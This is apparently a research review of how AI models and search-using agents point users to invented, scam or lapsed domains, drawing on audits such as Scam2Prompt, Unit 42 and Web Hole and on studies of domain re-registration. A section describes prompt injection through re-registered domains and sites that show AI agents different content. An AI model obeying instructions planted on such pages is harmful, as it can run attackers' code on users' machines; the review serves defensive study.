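Reading the page catches some of these cases, but a careful attacker could avoid detection. Zhang labels a page by whether a reader can use it, so a convincing page from a new holder would count as normal content. Onweller and colleagues had a language model judge whether each cited page was on the topic of the claim. That would probably expose a gambling site on a former charity's domain, but a copy of the charity's old page with one altered download link would pass. Registration records would be more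 informative, because a domain that lapsed and was then registered by someone else normally has a new creation date. None of these studies compared that date with the date of the text the model could have learned the address from.

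## Invented and malicious addresses in model answers

Audits of dead links do not cover whether a domain's holder misuses it or whether anyone follows a model's address there. Most of the evidence on these last steps towards harm concerns domains that had not lapsed. Some belonged to scam sites when developers collected the training text, and others are names that a model invented and an attacker registered.

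### Scam addresses in generated code

*Scam2Prompt* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 on programming requests based on the text of scam sites. The researchers took about 307,000 addresses from two industry lists and kept the 28,570 pages that still opened. Language models turned the text of these pages into 265,114 short requests that a developer might make, and the four models wrote code for them without searching the web. The researchers then checked every address in the code with three detection services and counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

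The share of malicious programs ranged from 3.19 to 5.94 per cent, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. The headline figure of 4.24 per cent is the average across the twelve combinations of models. Across all 1,056,132 programs, the share was 4.15 per cent.

These rates do not describe ordinary programming, because every request came from the text of a scam site and many named the site. All four models wrote malicious code for 3,150 of the requests, but 1,991 of those requests (63 per cent) contained a known scam address or domain, which a model could copy without remembering it. The other 1,159 requests are more informative, because the models had to supply the address themselves.

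The researchers used these requests to test newer models. They took all 1,159, added a random 400 that did name a scam address, removed unsuitable ones by hand and kept 1,377. Seven models released in 2025 gave these results:

| Model | Malicious, all 1,377 requests | Malicious, 1,035 requests naming no scam address | Stopped by the content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
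| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

The rates are far above 4.24 per cent because the researchers chose requests that had already led four earlier models to write malicious code. They call the set a stress test and warn against treating its results as the rate developers will encounter. When they gave the same set to GPT-4o again in November 2025, two months after the main test, it wrote malicious code for 50 per cent of the requests, down from 100 per cent. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Some decline is also normal when researchers select cases for an extreme result and then test them again.

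Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate comes from refusals. Of the programs it completed, 22 per cent were malicious. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, its advantage over GPT-5 was small enough to be due to chance.

### Memory or guesswork

A model can write a scam site's address from memory, or it can guess an address that happens to belong to one. The worked example in *Scam2Prompt* looks like a guess. The request named a Bitcoin-mixing service whose brand name has the form of a domain, and the models built an address from that name. One model added a comment that the address was an assumption to verify. The detectors flagged the address because its domain was already on a scam list.

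Other results point to memory. All four models in the main audit produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, nearly 60 per cent of the average model's total. This overlap is far larger than the one Li and Gao found among domains open for registration. *Scam2Prompt* concludes that these scam sites were visible enough for any large crawl of the web to collect them. But some of the overlap must come from requests that named a scam address, which all four models could copy.

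A test of three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3 avoids this problem. When the request named a scam address, the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters all wrote malicious code for about 46 per cent of requests. When the request named no scam address, the smallest model did so for 31 per cent and the two larger ones for about 40 per cent. That fits the earlier finding that larger models memorise more, but the researchers think it more likely that the smallest model writes shorter programs with fewer addresses in them.

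On balance, the audit is good evidence that harmful addresses persist in models. GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, was still supplying such addresses in September 2025. More recent training data did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same cutoff, January 2025, but Flash wrote malicious code more than three times as often.

The audit did not cover the domains' registration histories, so it cannot show how many of these sites were lapsed domains that later became scams.

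### The theft of 2024

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running code that ChatGPT had written. The trader had asked for a script to buy tokens on pump.fun, a Solana trading platform. According to *Scam2Prompt*, pump.fun had no official interface for programs to trade through, so third parties, some of them scammers, offered their own. ChatGPT's script connected to a server run by thieves and sent it the trader's private key, the secret that controls a cryptocurrency wallet. The script ran only after several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT, and the thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes.

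ChatGPT probably found the malicious address in this case through a live web search. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that a screenshot of the conversation shows a list of sources. The founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist also reported that the thieves' domain was only two months old, so it was registered almost a year after the training cutoff of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. Even so, people often cite the case as proof that models absorb malicious addresses in training, as *Scam2Prompt* does, and heise online's *ChatGPT* also blames poisoned training data.

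The theft is therefore poor evidence that addresses persist in a model, but it does show that a user may run code without checking an address in it. During the debugging, the trader never checked the address of the unfamiliar server that the code contacted. heise online notes that the code openly labelled the data it was about to send, and the trader blamed haste.

The thieves had also targeted AI tools. Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, a post for the security company Netcraft, describes how they promoted the fake interface with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. The GitHub accounts that shared the code had detailed profiles and credible activity. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some apparently using AI coding tools. Those copies may end up in the training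 data of later models. By August 2025 the thieves had moved their main site to a different domain, so anyone who still uses the copied code depends on an address that they may stop renewing.

### Domains that models invent

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, looked for invented domains that attackers later registered. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and its post names the company's web-filtering products as protection against the threat. The company therefore has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, though they may still be accurate.

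The team designed 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands to provoke invented addresses, and sent them to two small, low-cost models released in April and June 2025. The answers contained more than 2.1 million different addresses, of which threat databases flagged 13,229, or 0.61 per cent, as malicious. About two thirds of the flagged addresses were associated with malware and 16 per cent with phishing, or tricking people into revealing passwords or other secrets.

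Unit 42 describes the malicious addresses as hallucinated. It argues that the models can't have learned the domains because attackers registered them after both models were released. But an attacker registered one of these domains on 1 April 2025, before the second model came out.

The count of unregistered domains does not add up. Unit 42 says that 809,455 of the addresses, or 37 per cent, led to names that do not exist, and sorts them by the part that the model made up:

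| Part the model made up | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Path on a registered domain | 49.7% | 402,000 |
| Subdomain (a further name, such as shop.example.org) of a registered domain | 39.5% | 320,000 |
| The domain itself | 10.8% | 87,630 |

A stranger can register only the domains in the last row. Even if every address in that row had a different domain, there would be only 87,630. Yet Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, almost three times as many, and repeats this figure in its summary and conclusion.

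There are at least two possible explanations. The team may have counted every domain in the 809,455 addresses, including the registered ones. Or the subdomain row may include made-up names under unregistered domains, contrary to its description. In one of the team's own cases, the models produced an "admin" address under an unregistered domain. The path row is odd as well, because DNS looks up only the name of the server, so a made-up path cannot make a registered domain appear not to exist.

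The smaller number is safer to use because it follows from the published categories. On that number, about 4 per cent of all the addresses were on an unregistered domain. The larger number is not a reliable count of domains that attackers could buy.

Neither number shows how many of the domains had never existed. Like Li and Gao, Unit 42 classed a domain as invented if nobody held it at the time of the check, so the domains classed as invented could include lapsed ones.

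### Names that attackers registered

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and checked new registrations against it. The post describes six cases:

| Brand imitated | Time from the model's answer to registration | What happened at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Fake shop that collected card and bank details |
| National postal service | 51 days | Imitation site offering a malicious Android app |
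| Betting company | 45 days | Fake login page for users in Bangladesh |
| Competing betting company | 40 days | Similar page by the same attacker |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | No attack described |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months before the answer | Fake site that collected the login details of company database administrators |

The post's summary says the lead times started at 18 days, but the shortest among these cases is 23.

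These cases show that attackers use names that models also produce, but not that the attackers got the names from a model. Several of the names combine a brand with an ordinary word such as "login" or "business", and phishers have long used such combinations. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how language models judge domain names, gives a brand followed by "login" as its example of a name that can support phishing. An attacker could easily think of such a name without a model, and a watch list with tens of thousands of names for 913 popular brands would probably match a few new phishing sites by chance.

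In the 23-day case, the attacker had used an AI coding assistant, and Unit 42 concludes that the attacker found the domain the same way Unit 42's own system did. The recovered files show that the assistant helped copy the real shop's pages and write the fake site's software, but the post reports no sign that the assistant suggested the domain. A better test would be whether attackers registered names on the watch list more often than equally plausible names that the models had not produced. Unit 42 did not make that comparison or say how many names on the list attackers had registered in total.

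The two bank cases matter most for lapsed domains, because both involve re-registration. The name imitating the European bank had been registered before. The model may have made it up independently, or it may have learned it from an old page. The domain had lapsed, and someone new registered it 35 days after a model had produced it. This may be the closest published example of a model naming a domain that someone then re-registered. But Unit 42 identifies neither the earlier holder nor the new one, and describes no misuse.

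When a model produced the domain name imitating the bank in the United Arab Emirates, an attacker had already used it for nearly a year. The team examined the domain after noticing that someone was registering it again. Models can therefore still give out a domain after an attacker has used it and it has become available to register again.

### Login pages

Rashid reports a smaller test that used ordinary questions. Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. The answers contained 131 different server names on 97 domains:

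| Status of the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belonged to the right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Unregistered, parked or without active content | 28 | 29% |
| Belonged to an unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

According to the post's opening, 34 per cent of the 131 server names were outside the brands' control, but the counts show that this is the share of the 97 domains. For a sample this small, sampling error alone gives a range of about 25 to 44 per cent.

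Rashid also infers that more than one in three users could be sent to a site the brand does not own. This does not follow, because the test counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. If a model gives the correct domain 99 times and a wrong one once, half of the distinct domains are wrong, but only 1 per cent of the answers are. The post does not give the share of wrong answers.

The group of 28 domains also mixes different risks. Anyone could buy the unregistered domains, but the parked ones and the registered ones with no content already have owners. Rashid does not give a count for each type or say whether any of the domains once belonged to the brands. Smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global companies, which Rashid attributes to their rarity in training data. If so, most of the wrong domains were probably guesses, since a model is unlikely to remember an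 address it has seldom seen.

In June 2026 Netcraft repeated the exercise on a larger scale, asking four AI services that answer from the web nearly 3,000 questions. According to the company's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the wrong links now led to working sites run by attackers, whereas those in the 2025 test had mostly led to unclaimed and parked domains. The newer systems searched the web, and a search is much more likely to find a working site than an empty domain, so the change does not mean that attackers bought the domains from the 2025 test.

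### Shops that have closed

Everyday use of chatbots can expose shoppers to fake shops. Landymore (2026) describes a test by the company Podqi, covering about 151 brands, in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Risky shops appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57 per cent recommended it, 34 per cent listed it without comment and 9 per cent warned against it. The risky shops included imitations of working retailers, sites posing as retailers that had closed, and sellers of counterfeit goods, so the figures do not measure how often a closed business was involved.

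Futurism describes a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration in January 2026. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT recommended clones of the retailer's old online shop to people who asked for its bags. The scammers did not need the old domain, because customers were still looking for the brand and there was no longer an official site to compete with. Taking over a lapsed domain is therefore only one way to exploit an organisation that a model or its users still remember.

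The Tom's Guide article *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT* describes how a reporter lost the money to a fake shop that ChatGPT had recommended. OpenAI replied that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping results.

### How invented and lapsed domains differ

Both kinds of domain can reach a user through a model's answer, but they have little else in common:

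| | Invented domain | Lapsed domain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier holder | None | A person or organisation |
| Old links and regular visitors | None | Often both |
| Source of visits | Model answers and copies of them | Model answers, old links, bookmarks, email and software |
| History visible to security tools | None | Possibly years of honest use |
| Effect of removing known scam sites from training data | None | None, if the site was honest at the time |

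Models repeat the same invented address across answers, and they should repeat a remembered one at least as reliably. The domain in the 23-day case appeared in answers from both models Unit 42 tested, at all three randomness settings, including the most predictable.

Someone who, like the trader in 2024, trusts an unfamiliar address in generated code is unlikely to be more careful with a lapsed domain that belonged to a known project for ten years. Checking it may even mislead them, because a search for the name will turn up old pages that recommend it.

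The attackers' speed is a less reliable guide to what would happen with lapsed domains. Unit 42 found that malicious content appeared within hours of registration, and a new holder could set up a site on a lapsed domain just as quickly. But the 23 to 51 days before registration reflect how long it took someone to choose a name that had never been on the market, whereas a lapsed domain with many links pointing to it can attract buyers as soon as the registry releases it.

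None of these rates can be applied outside the setting where it was measured. The 4.24 per cent from *Scam2Prompt* comes from requests based on scam sites, and the 12.9 to 47.3 per cent comes from the hardest of those requests. Unit 42's 0.61 per cent comes from prompts designed to provoke invented addresses, and Netcraft's 34 per cent is a share of domains, not of answers.

*Scam2Prompt* proposes that developers remove suspicious addresses from training data. This would help with sites that were already known scams. It would not help with lapsed domains, because their sites were still legitimate when the developer collected the text, or with invented domains, because they are not in the data.

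Visits to these addresses are the least studied part of the problem. The theft and the $150 purchase are single cases, and none of the audits counted how many people followed the addresses they tested. Such a count would be fairly simple for an invented domain, since most visitors could only have got the name from a model. A lapsed domain also receives visitors from its old links, so its new holder can profit even if no model mentions it. A researcher would have to separate the two kinds of traffic to measure how many visits the models add.

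## Assistants that search the web

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so the addresses they give need not come from the model's memory. But search can also return outdated addresses, because a search engine doesn't check the live web for each question. It consults an index, a stored collection of pages its software has visited, and ranks those pages partly by how many other sites link to them. Both the pages and the links can be out of date.

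Earlier evidence suggests this. Rao and colleagues interpreted the stale links in research assistants' answers as a sign of old index entries. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, links from search were stale about twice as often as links from memory.

### Lapsed domains in search results

In October 2026 the security company AIR Security published research on this problem under the name "Web Hole". *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the researchers compiled about 2,000 queries an agent might send in an ordinary session and checked roughly 6,500 sites. The search results still included 36 sites with unregistered domains that anyone could buy.

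That is about one site in 180. Li and Gao found a higher share of available domains in generated code, but their count included names that the models had made up. A search index lists pages that the search engine's software has visited, so the 36 domains almost certainly had working sites at some point. Web Hole therefore gives a cleaner count of lapsed domains.

The figure is also a minimum, because a lapsed domain that someone had re-registered would have passed the check. The share of affected queries is harder to work out. If each of the 36 domains came up for a different query and no other, 1.8 per cent of the queries would have returned one, but a highly ranked site could come up many times. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves, and both of their example domains came up for programming questions. Rates may be quite different for other subjects.

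*Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the research, describes how Anthropic's Claude searches the web. Claude sends a query to a search tool and receives a list of pages with short descriptions. If it needs more, a second tool loads one of the pages, and a language model summarises the text for Claude. The search index therefore influences which page Claude opens, but the text comes from whoever holds the domain that day. If nobody holds it, the page fails to load and little harm follows. If someone re-registers the domain, the site may keep its old place in the results for some time, because the index can lag behind the change.

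AIR documented no attacks through the 36 domains. Antipov notes that the researchers described a possible route of attack and offered no evidence of mass break-ins. Web Hole is good evidence that lapsed domains reach assistants through search, but it does not measure how often people re-register or misuse such domains.

### When the assistant can run commands

Someone who gets a bad link from a chatbot has to open it, and usually has to enter a password or install something, before any harm is done. An agent opens pages as part of its search, without a person choosing to visit them. The page's text then enters the agent's context, the working text that also holds the user's request. Language models don't reliably distinguish the page's text from the user's request, so a model may follow instructions on the page as if the user had given them. Researchers call this prompt injection.

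The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. According to Antipov, an assistant that only summarises what it finds is likely to give a distorted answer, while an agent with access to a terminal, a program for typing commands to a computer, could run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

The user may also have little chance of noticing. Lagonsin points out that some tools return a model-written summary instead of the page itself, so the user can't easily see which text influenced the agent. AIR also found sites that showed AI agents different content from what they showed ordinary browsers, so a person who checked such a site by hand would see nothing wrong.

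Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint both found real web pages where attackers had put instructions aimed at AI agents. None of the published cases involves a lapsed domain, but someone who registers one could put the same kind of instructions on it.

Web search also doesn't protect an agent when a genuine, current page points to a name that nobody has registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that researchers found such references on 120 domains, in files that companies publish to help AI agents. When the researchers registered one of the missing package names, a large company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour,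 researchers find* (2026).

### Old domains with new owners

The clearest cases of an assistant citing taken-over sites come from the search-marketing agency Digitaloft. In 2025 its managing director, James Brockbank, asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos and bookmakers and checked the history of the sites it cited. One list of casinos was on the former domain of an arts charity that closed in 2018. About 9,100 other domains linked to it, including those of the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg. When asked about the best bookmakers, ChatGPT cited pages on the former domains of two charities, one of which worked on drug and alcohol misuse, and of a British bag retailer.

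The page on the arts charity's old domain promoted casinos outside GamStop, the scheme that lets people in Britain bar themselves from gambling sites. A user who had joined GamStop to stop gambling could have received a list of casinos it didn't cover, supported by a link to what looked like a well-known charity's website.

All the pages Brockbank found were dated the previous month, and ChatGPT's search had picked up the new content, so its index was up to date for these sites. He thinks ChatGPT chose them because of the domains' residual trust. If so, an index can list a site's latest pages and still rank them on a previous owner's reputation. The pages were newer than the model's training data, so it could hardly have produced these links from memory alone, and search introduced the bad sources.

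Brockbank's explanation is plausible but untested, since outsiders can't see how ChatGPT ranks its sources. He also suggests that it prefers recent pages, which would favour a new holder who posts fresh lists. He concedes that the sites' operators may have been trying to raise other sites in ordinary search results, and that ChatGPT cited the pages as a side effect. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* rightly describes the work as personal testing, not a comprehensive study. Brockbank concentrated on gambling because the examples were so common there, and he gives no rate.

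Digitaloft separates these domains from hacked sites, which ChatGPT also cited. A practising lawyer in California and an American summer camp still ran their own sites, but someone had apparently broken in and added casino pages. A break-in leaves a domain's creation date unchanged, so a check of that date would miss it. Digitaloft calls the first group "expired", but an old copy of a site can't show whether its domain lapsed or the owner sold it.

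### Lookalike shops and mixed counts

Larger tests give rates, but most count several kinds of bad site together. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, ran the shopping test described earlier. A risky shop appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. The test ran in two rounds and produced 6,795 answers, about 9 per cent of which contained a risky site (Antipov 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*).

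Podqi counted every mention of a risky site, even one that came with a warning. ChatGPT warned the user in 24 per cent of its risky answers, so about 6 per cent of all its answers included such a site without a warning. Questions about regional shops and international delivery led to risky sites most often, in 16 per cent of answers. The assistants sometimes presented a regional shop for a brand that has none, and Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones.

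Podqi also counted abandoned domains as risky. Antipov gives no breakdown, so the 9 per cent can't be read as a rate for lapsed domains. Counting them still makes sense because, as Antipov notes, a link that is dead when the assistant gives it can lead to a working fake shop later, after a scammer has acquired the domain. A shopper who returns to the old conversation could then follow the link to the fake shop.

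Ask Silver's cases, by contrast, clearly involve lookalike domains, which are new names chosen to resemble a real one. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) lists several names used to imitate Russell & Bromley, the failed British retailer. The fake shops, which offered discounts of up to 80 per cent, combined the brand with a place or a word such as "official". None of the listed names is the retailer's old domain.

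Ask Silver also found copies of the homeware retailer Dunelm, which is still trading, so the scam does not depend on a retailer closing, though a closure may make the fraud easier. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT with malicious content. OpenAI responded by removing the shops from its search index, so a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT found them through search.

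Two further tests cover malicious content more generally. Netcraft's June 2026 test of login questions produced 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. AIR's *WebSec Benchmark* sent 4,719 ordinary programming queries to each of eight search services that supply results to AI agents, according to *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026). The rates below use different units, and only Web Hole measures lapsed domains separately.

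| Test | What the researchers counted | Rate | Lapsed domains counted separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Hole | Sites on unregistered domains | 0.55% of sites | Yes, if nobody had re-registered them |
| Netcraft | Malicious links | 0.28% of links; 1.7% of answers had at least one | No |
| WebSec Benchmark | Searches that returned known malicious content | 1.4% of searches | No |
| Podqi | Answers that mentioned a risky shop | About 9% of answers | No |

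In the benchmark, 534 of 37,752 searches returned known malicious content. The rates for individual services ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. Because the researchers looked for content already known to be malicious, they would have missed a newly taken-over site that nobody had reported.

Podqi's rate is the highest partly because it used the widest definition and questions that encouraged assistants to look beyond a brand's main shop. A user who asks for alternative sellers will get more unfamiliar domains than one who asks where to log in. The gap between 9 per cent and 1.7 per cent is therefore weak evidence that shopping answers are more dangerous than login answers.

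### What search changes

Search replaces the model's old snapshot of the web with an index that can also be out of date but is easier to correct. OpenAI could remove the fake shops from the index without retraining a model. Podqi's share of risky answers fell from 12 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the second, within the same month. The services may have improved in between, or the drop may be ordinary variation, but a model's weights would not have changed on their own. Removal still comes late, because someone first has to find and report the site, and each search provider has to update its own index.

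Search probably also reduces the number of invented addresses, since a search engine can return only pages it has found. It probably helps less with taken-over sites, because they combine recent text with an old reputation, and search engines tend to rank pages higher for both.

None of these studies put the same questions to the same assistant with and without search, so the overall effect of search on risk is unknown. Netcraft's two tests come nearest, but their results are not directly comparable. In the 2025 test of assistants without browsing, which Rashid reported, 34 per cent of the domains were outside the brands' control, but that figure includes unregistered domains and harmless businesses. In the 2026 test, 0.28 per cent of the links were malicious, which counts only sites that attackers used. The questions and the models also differed. Techlicious adds that Netcraft's 2025 post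 named only a family of models and did not say that it had used a live chatbot able to check its links.

A direct comparison would need little data beyond what these tests already collected. Researchers would ask each question once with search on and once with it off, then check registration records to see which domains in the answers had changed owners.

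## What happens to domains after they lapse

Researchers have measured how often someone new registers a lapsed domain, what the new holder does with it, and who still visits it. Their figures cover lapsed domains in general, most of which never had much of an audience, so they need some adjustment for the better-known domains that models remember.

### How many lapse, and how quickly others take them

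Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues report in *Game of Registrars* (2017) that the .com registry deleted about 73,000 domains a day in the summer of 2016. At that rate, about a fifth of the 131 million .com domains then registered would be deleted each year. That implies an average yearly renewal rate of about 80 per cent, one of the four rates assumed in the earlier estimate.

Established domains lapse less often than average. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) followed domains linked to Java software packages or cryptocurrency wallets. The largest loss came at the first renewal, and losses shrank each year after that. Software publishers who joined the Java archive between 2009 and 2012 kept their domains much longer than those who joined later. Both patterns support the earlier warning that the average rate overstates losses among well-known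 domains.

Most lapsed domains stay unregistered for months. Lauinger and colleagues listed the roughly 2.6 million domains due for deletion in the four weeks from late July 2016 and looked up their registration records every two weeks until mid-December. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Ending | Domains due for deletion | Re-registered the same day | Re-registered by mid-December |
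|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 2.1 million | 10.1% | About 16% |
| .net | 255,000 | 6.6% | About 13% |
| .org | 169,000 | 4.7% | About 9% |
| .biz | 51,000 | 1.8% | About 6% |

Demand is strongest on the first day. Once 10 per cent of the .com names had been re-registered, another 5 per cent took about a month. More than half of the same-day .org re-registrations happened within 30 seconds, so a person trying by hand has almost no chance. Drop-catching services flood the registry with automated requests in those seconds. Because each registrar can send only a limited number, the services collect registrar accreditations, which cost more than $4,000 a year each. In early 2017, three services controlled 75 per cent of all accredited registrars. In August 2016, more than 99.9 per cent of attempts to register a .com domain failed, mostly because a drop-catching service had asked for a name too early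 or lost it to a rival.

Buyers strongly prefer domains that still have an audience. On the day of release, they re-registered over 80 per cent of .com domains with more than 100,000 recorded visitors, 50 per cent of those with 10,000 to 100,000, and 5 per cent of those with fewer than 1,000.

A 2017 dataset gives a closer stand-in for the domains that models remember, because it covers whether the old site left a trace in the Wayback Machine. Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues, in *Panning for gold.com* (2018), tracked 28 million expiring .com, .net and .org domains over nine months. From ten days of releases they compared 98,817 domains that buyers took at once with 873,854 that stayed free for two months. The archive had records for 10.8 per cent of the first group and 3.2 per cent of the second. The share of archived domains that buyers took at once is therefore

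(98,817 × 0.108) ÷ (98,817 × 0.108 + 873,854 × 0.032) ≈ 28 per cent,

compared with 10 per cent for all the domains in the comparison. The same calculation for sites that had been among the million most visited gives about 38 per cent. These figures are approximate, since the comparison leaves out domains that found a buyer between the first day and the end of the second month. Still, they support the earlier suspicion that the general rate of re-registration is too low for addresses that models recall. A site with enough readers and links to enter a model's memory may be three or four times as likely as an ordinary one to find a buyer immediately.

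Some expired domains change hands without being deleted. Lauinger and colleagues found about 70,600 .com domains that registrars had offered for sale after expiry and that were never deleted, compared with 215,600 that buyers re-registered on the day of release. They think only a small fraction of the 70,600 were late renewals by the old holder. If so, nearly one in four of these quick changes of holder kept the original creation date, and a check for a new date would miss them.

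### The market in 2026

Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations a day under generic endings in the first half of 2026, nearly 20 per cent of all new registrations under those endings. The share was 24.5 per cent for .com and nearly 30 per cent for .net and .xyz. Including the country-code endings Infoblox could observe, the total was about 65,000 a day.

These shares look much higher than those from 2016, when same-day re-registrations made up at most 9.5 per cent of new .com domains. But Infoblox also counts names that had been free for years, so the two figures can't show how much the market has grown. Its count is also incomplete because many national registries do not publish the creation dates it relies on.

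Ordinary domain retailers now handle much of the re-registration of lapsed domains. GoDaddy registered a median of 5,246 lapsed domains a day and Namecheap 4,385, ahead of the specialist service DropCatch.com with 3,568. If nobody registers a lapsed domain in the first seconds after it becomes available, anyone can register it at the normal price.

Miramirkhani and colleagues offer the best breakdown of the buyers. They grouped three months of registrations from 2017 by the new holder's email address and found 31,731 buyers. The 98.4 per cent who had bought fewer than 100 domains each held 12 per cent of the names between them. Dealers with 100 to 10,000 domains held 27 per cent. A handful of drop-catching services held 60 per cent and would later pass many of these on to customers. Most registration records now hide the holder's name, so the study would be hard to repeat. In 2026 Infoblox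 tried to establish what buyers wanted the domains for but gave up, partly because a speculator's temporary page can look like an ordinary owner's unfinished site.

Infoblox lost a domain that it used internally after staff missed the renewal messages. The new holder asked for $40,000 to return it. Infoblox declined, and the asking price is now above $52,000. Security researchers also buy lapsed domains to keep them away from criminals, so re-registration alone is not a sign of bad intent.

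### What the new holders do

Most new holders want to make money from the remaining visitors or by reselling the domain. Miramirkhani and colleagues loaded the sites of 375,537 re-registered domains one month after release. About 69 per cent showed advertising or offered the name for sale, 18 per cent gave an error, and at most 10.4 per cent had real content. Lauinger and colleagues checked 50 random domains after six months and found 23 parked pages, nine sites advertising casinos and one malicious site.

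The summary table gives the wrong rate of malicious sites for the larger sample. It lists 0.2 per cent, but the text reports 5,905 malicious domains, which is 1.6 per cent. The table's total adds up only if the entry is about 2 per cent, so a misplaced decimal point is a likely explanation.

A follow-up on a different sample gives a similar rate. The researchers took 145,087 domains that buyers had caught within ten days of release, and six months later looked them up in VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security products. Of the 3,893 domains with a malicious history, 19.9 per cent had turned malicious again. The rate among the rest was only 1.2 per cent, but there were far more of them:

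| History before the lapse | Domains | Later malicious | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be malicious | 3,893 | 19.9% | 775 |
| No malicious record | 141,194 | 1.2% | 1,700 |

About 1.7 per cent of the re-registered domains turned malicious. More than two thirds of those had no earlier record of malicious use, so removing known malicious sites from training data would have missed them.

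A few buyers account for much of the misuse. After excluding drop-catching services and similar intermediaries, Miramirkhani and colleagues found 812 holders who had turned at least one clean domain malicious. These holders had caught 105,112 domains, or 10 per cent of all domains caught during the 80-day study. The researchers call this a lower bound on malicious drop-catching. That is doubtful, because the figure includes every domain those holders bought, even if a dealer had thousands of domains and only one was malicious.

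Lever and colleagues made the first large count of misuse by comparing 179 million domains that expired between 2008 and 2015 with public blocklists and records of the addresses that malware contacts. They found 27,758 domains that appeared on a blocklist only after expiring, or 8.7 per cent of all the blocklisted domains in their data. They also found 238,279 domains that malware contacted after expiry, but they acknowledge that this is much weaker evidence of misuse because malware also contacts harmless sites.

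The number of blocklisted domains grew from 784 between 2009 and 2012 to more than 9,000 in 2014 alone. Some of that growth comes from the method, because the researchers' record of expired domains began in late 2008 and domains took an average of 692 days after expiring to appear on a blocklist. In 2010, few of the recorded domains had had time to reach a blocklist, while by 2014 the researchers had six years of expired domains to match against blocklists. The rise was more than tenfold, though, which is probably too large for the method alone to explain.

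One case in the same paper resembles the route through a model's memory. An unofficial archive of multimedia software for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, became popular, and many blogs and how-to guides, the kind of text that language models learn from, told readers to add its address to their computers. Its operator moved to a new domain and let the old one expire, and a stranger registered it. Computers set up according to the old guides then looked to the stranger's domain for software updates, and Debian's maintainers had to ask users to remove the address by hand. Debian's signature system can expose altered packages, but users could ignore its warnings.

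### A criminal buyer with a budget

Infoblox's *7 million in expired domains fuel a streaming empire* (2026) describes a group, which the company calls Sable Squirrel, that controls more than 10,000 domains. Most support pirated football streams that lead a largely Vietnamese audience to betting sites. Some of the domains are cheap new names that resemble the group's own brands. The rest once belonged to newspapers, charities, universities and companies, and include the former sites of a General Electric health campaign and a failed British advertising company. Thousands of other websites still contact the advertising company's domain every day.

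The $7 million figure is an extrapolation. Infoblox could find prices for about 160 purchases, which came to just over $430,000, or roughly $2,700 each. At that price, $7 million would buy about 2,600 domains, a quarter of the group's stock. The real sum could be quite different if the purchases with a traceable price were unusually expensive. Most of the money went through GoDaddy, which auctions its customers' expired names before releasing them, so some of these domains may never have lapsed in the sense used here.

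Among the group's domains with a known purchase date, 24 per cent went live on the same day, about three quarters within a week and 94 per cent within two weeks. From November 2025 the group also configured 405 of its domains, many of which had been streaming sites for months or years, as control servers for malware. A person who opened one of these domains saw live football, while an infected computer could receive commands through it. About 12 per cent of the customer networks in one Infoblox service looked up at least one of these domains. Infoblox has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection against such domains, but its account is unusually specific about what it could and could not confirm.

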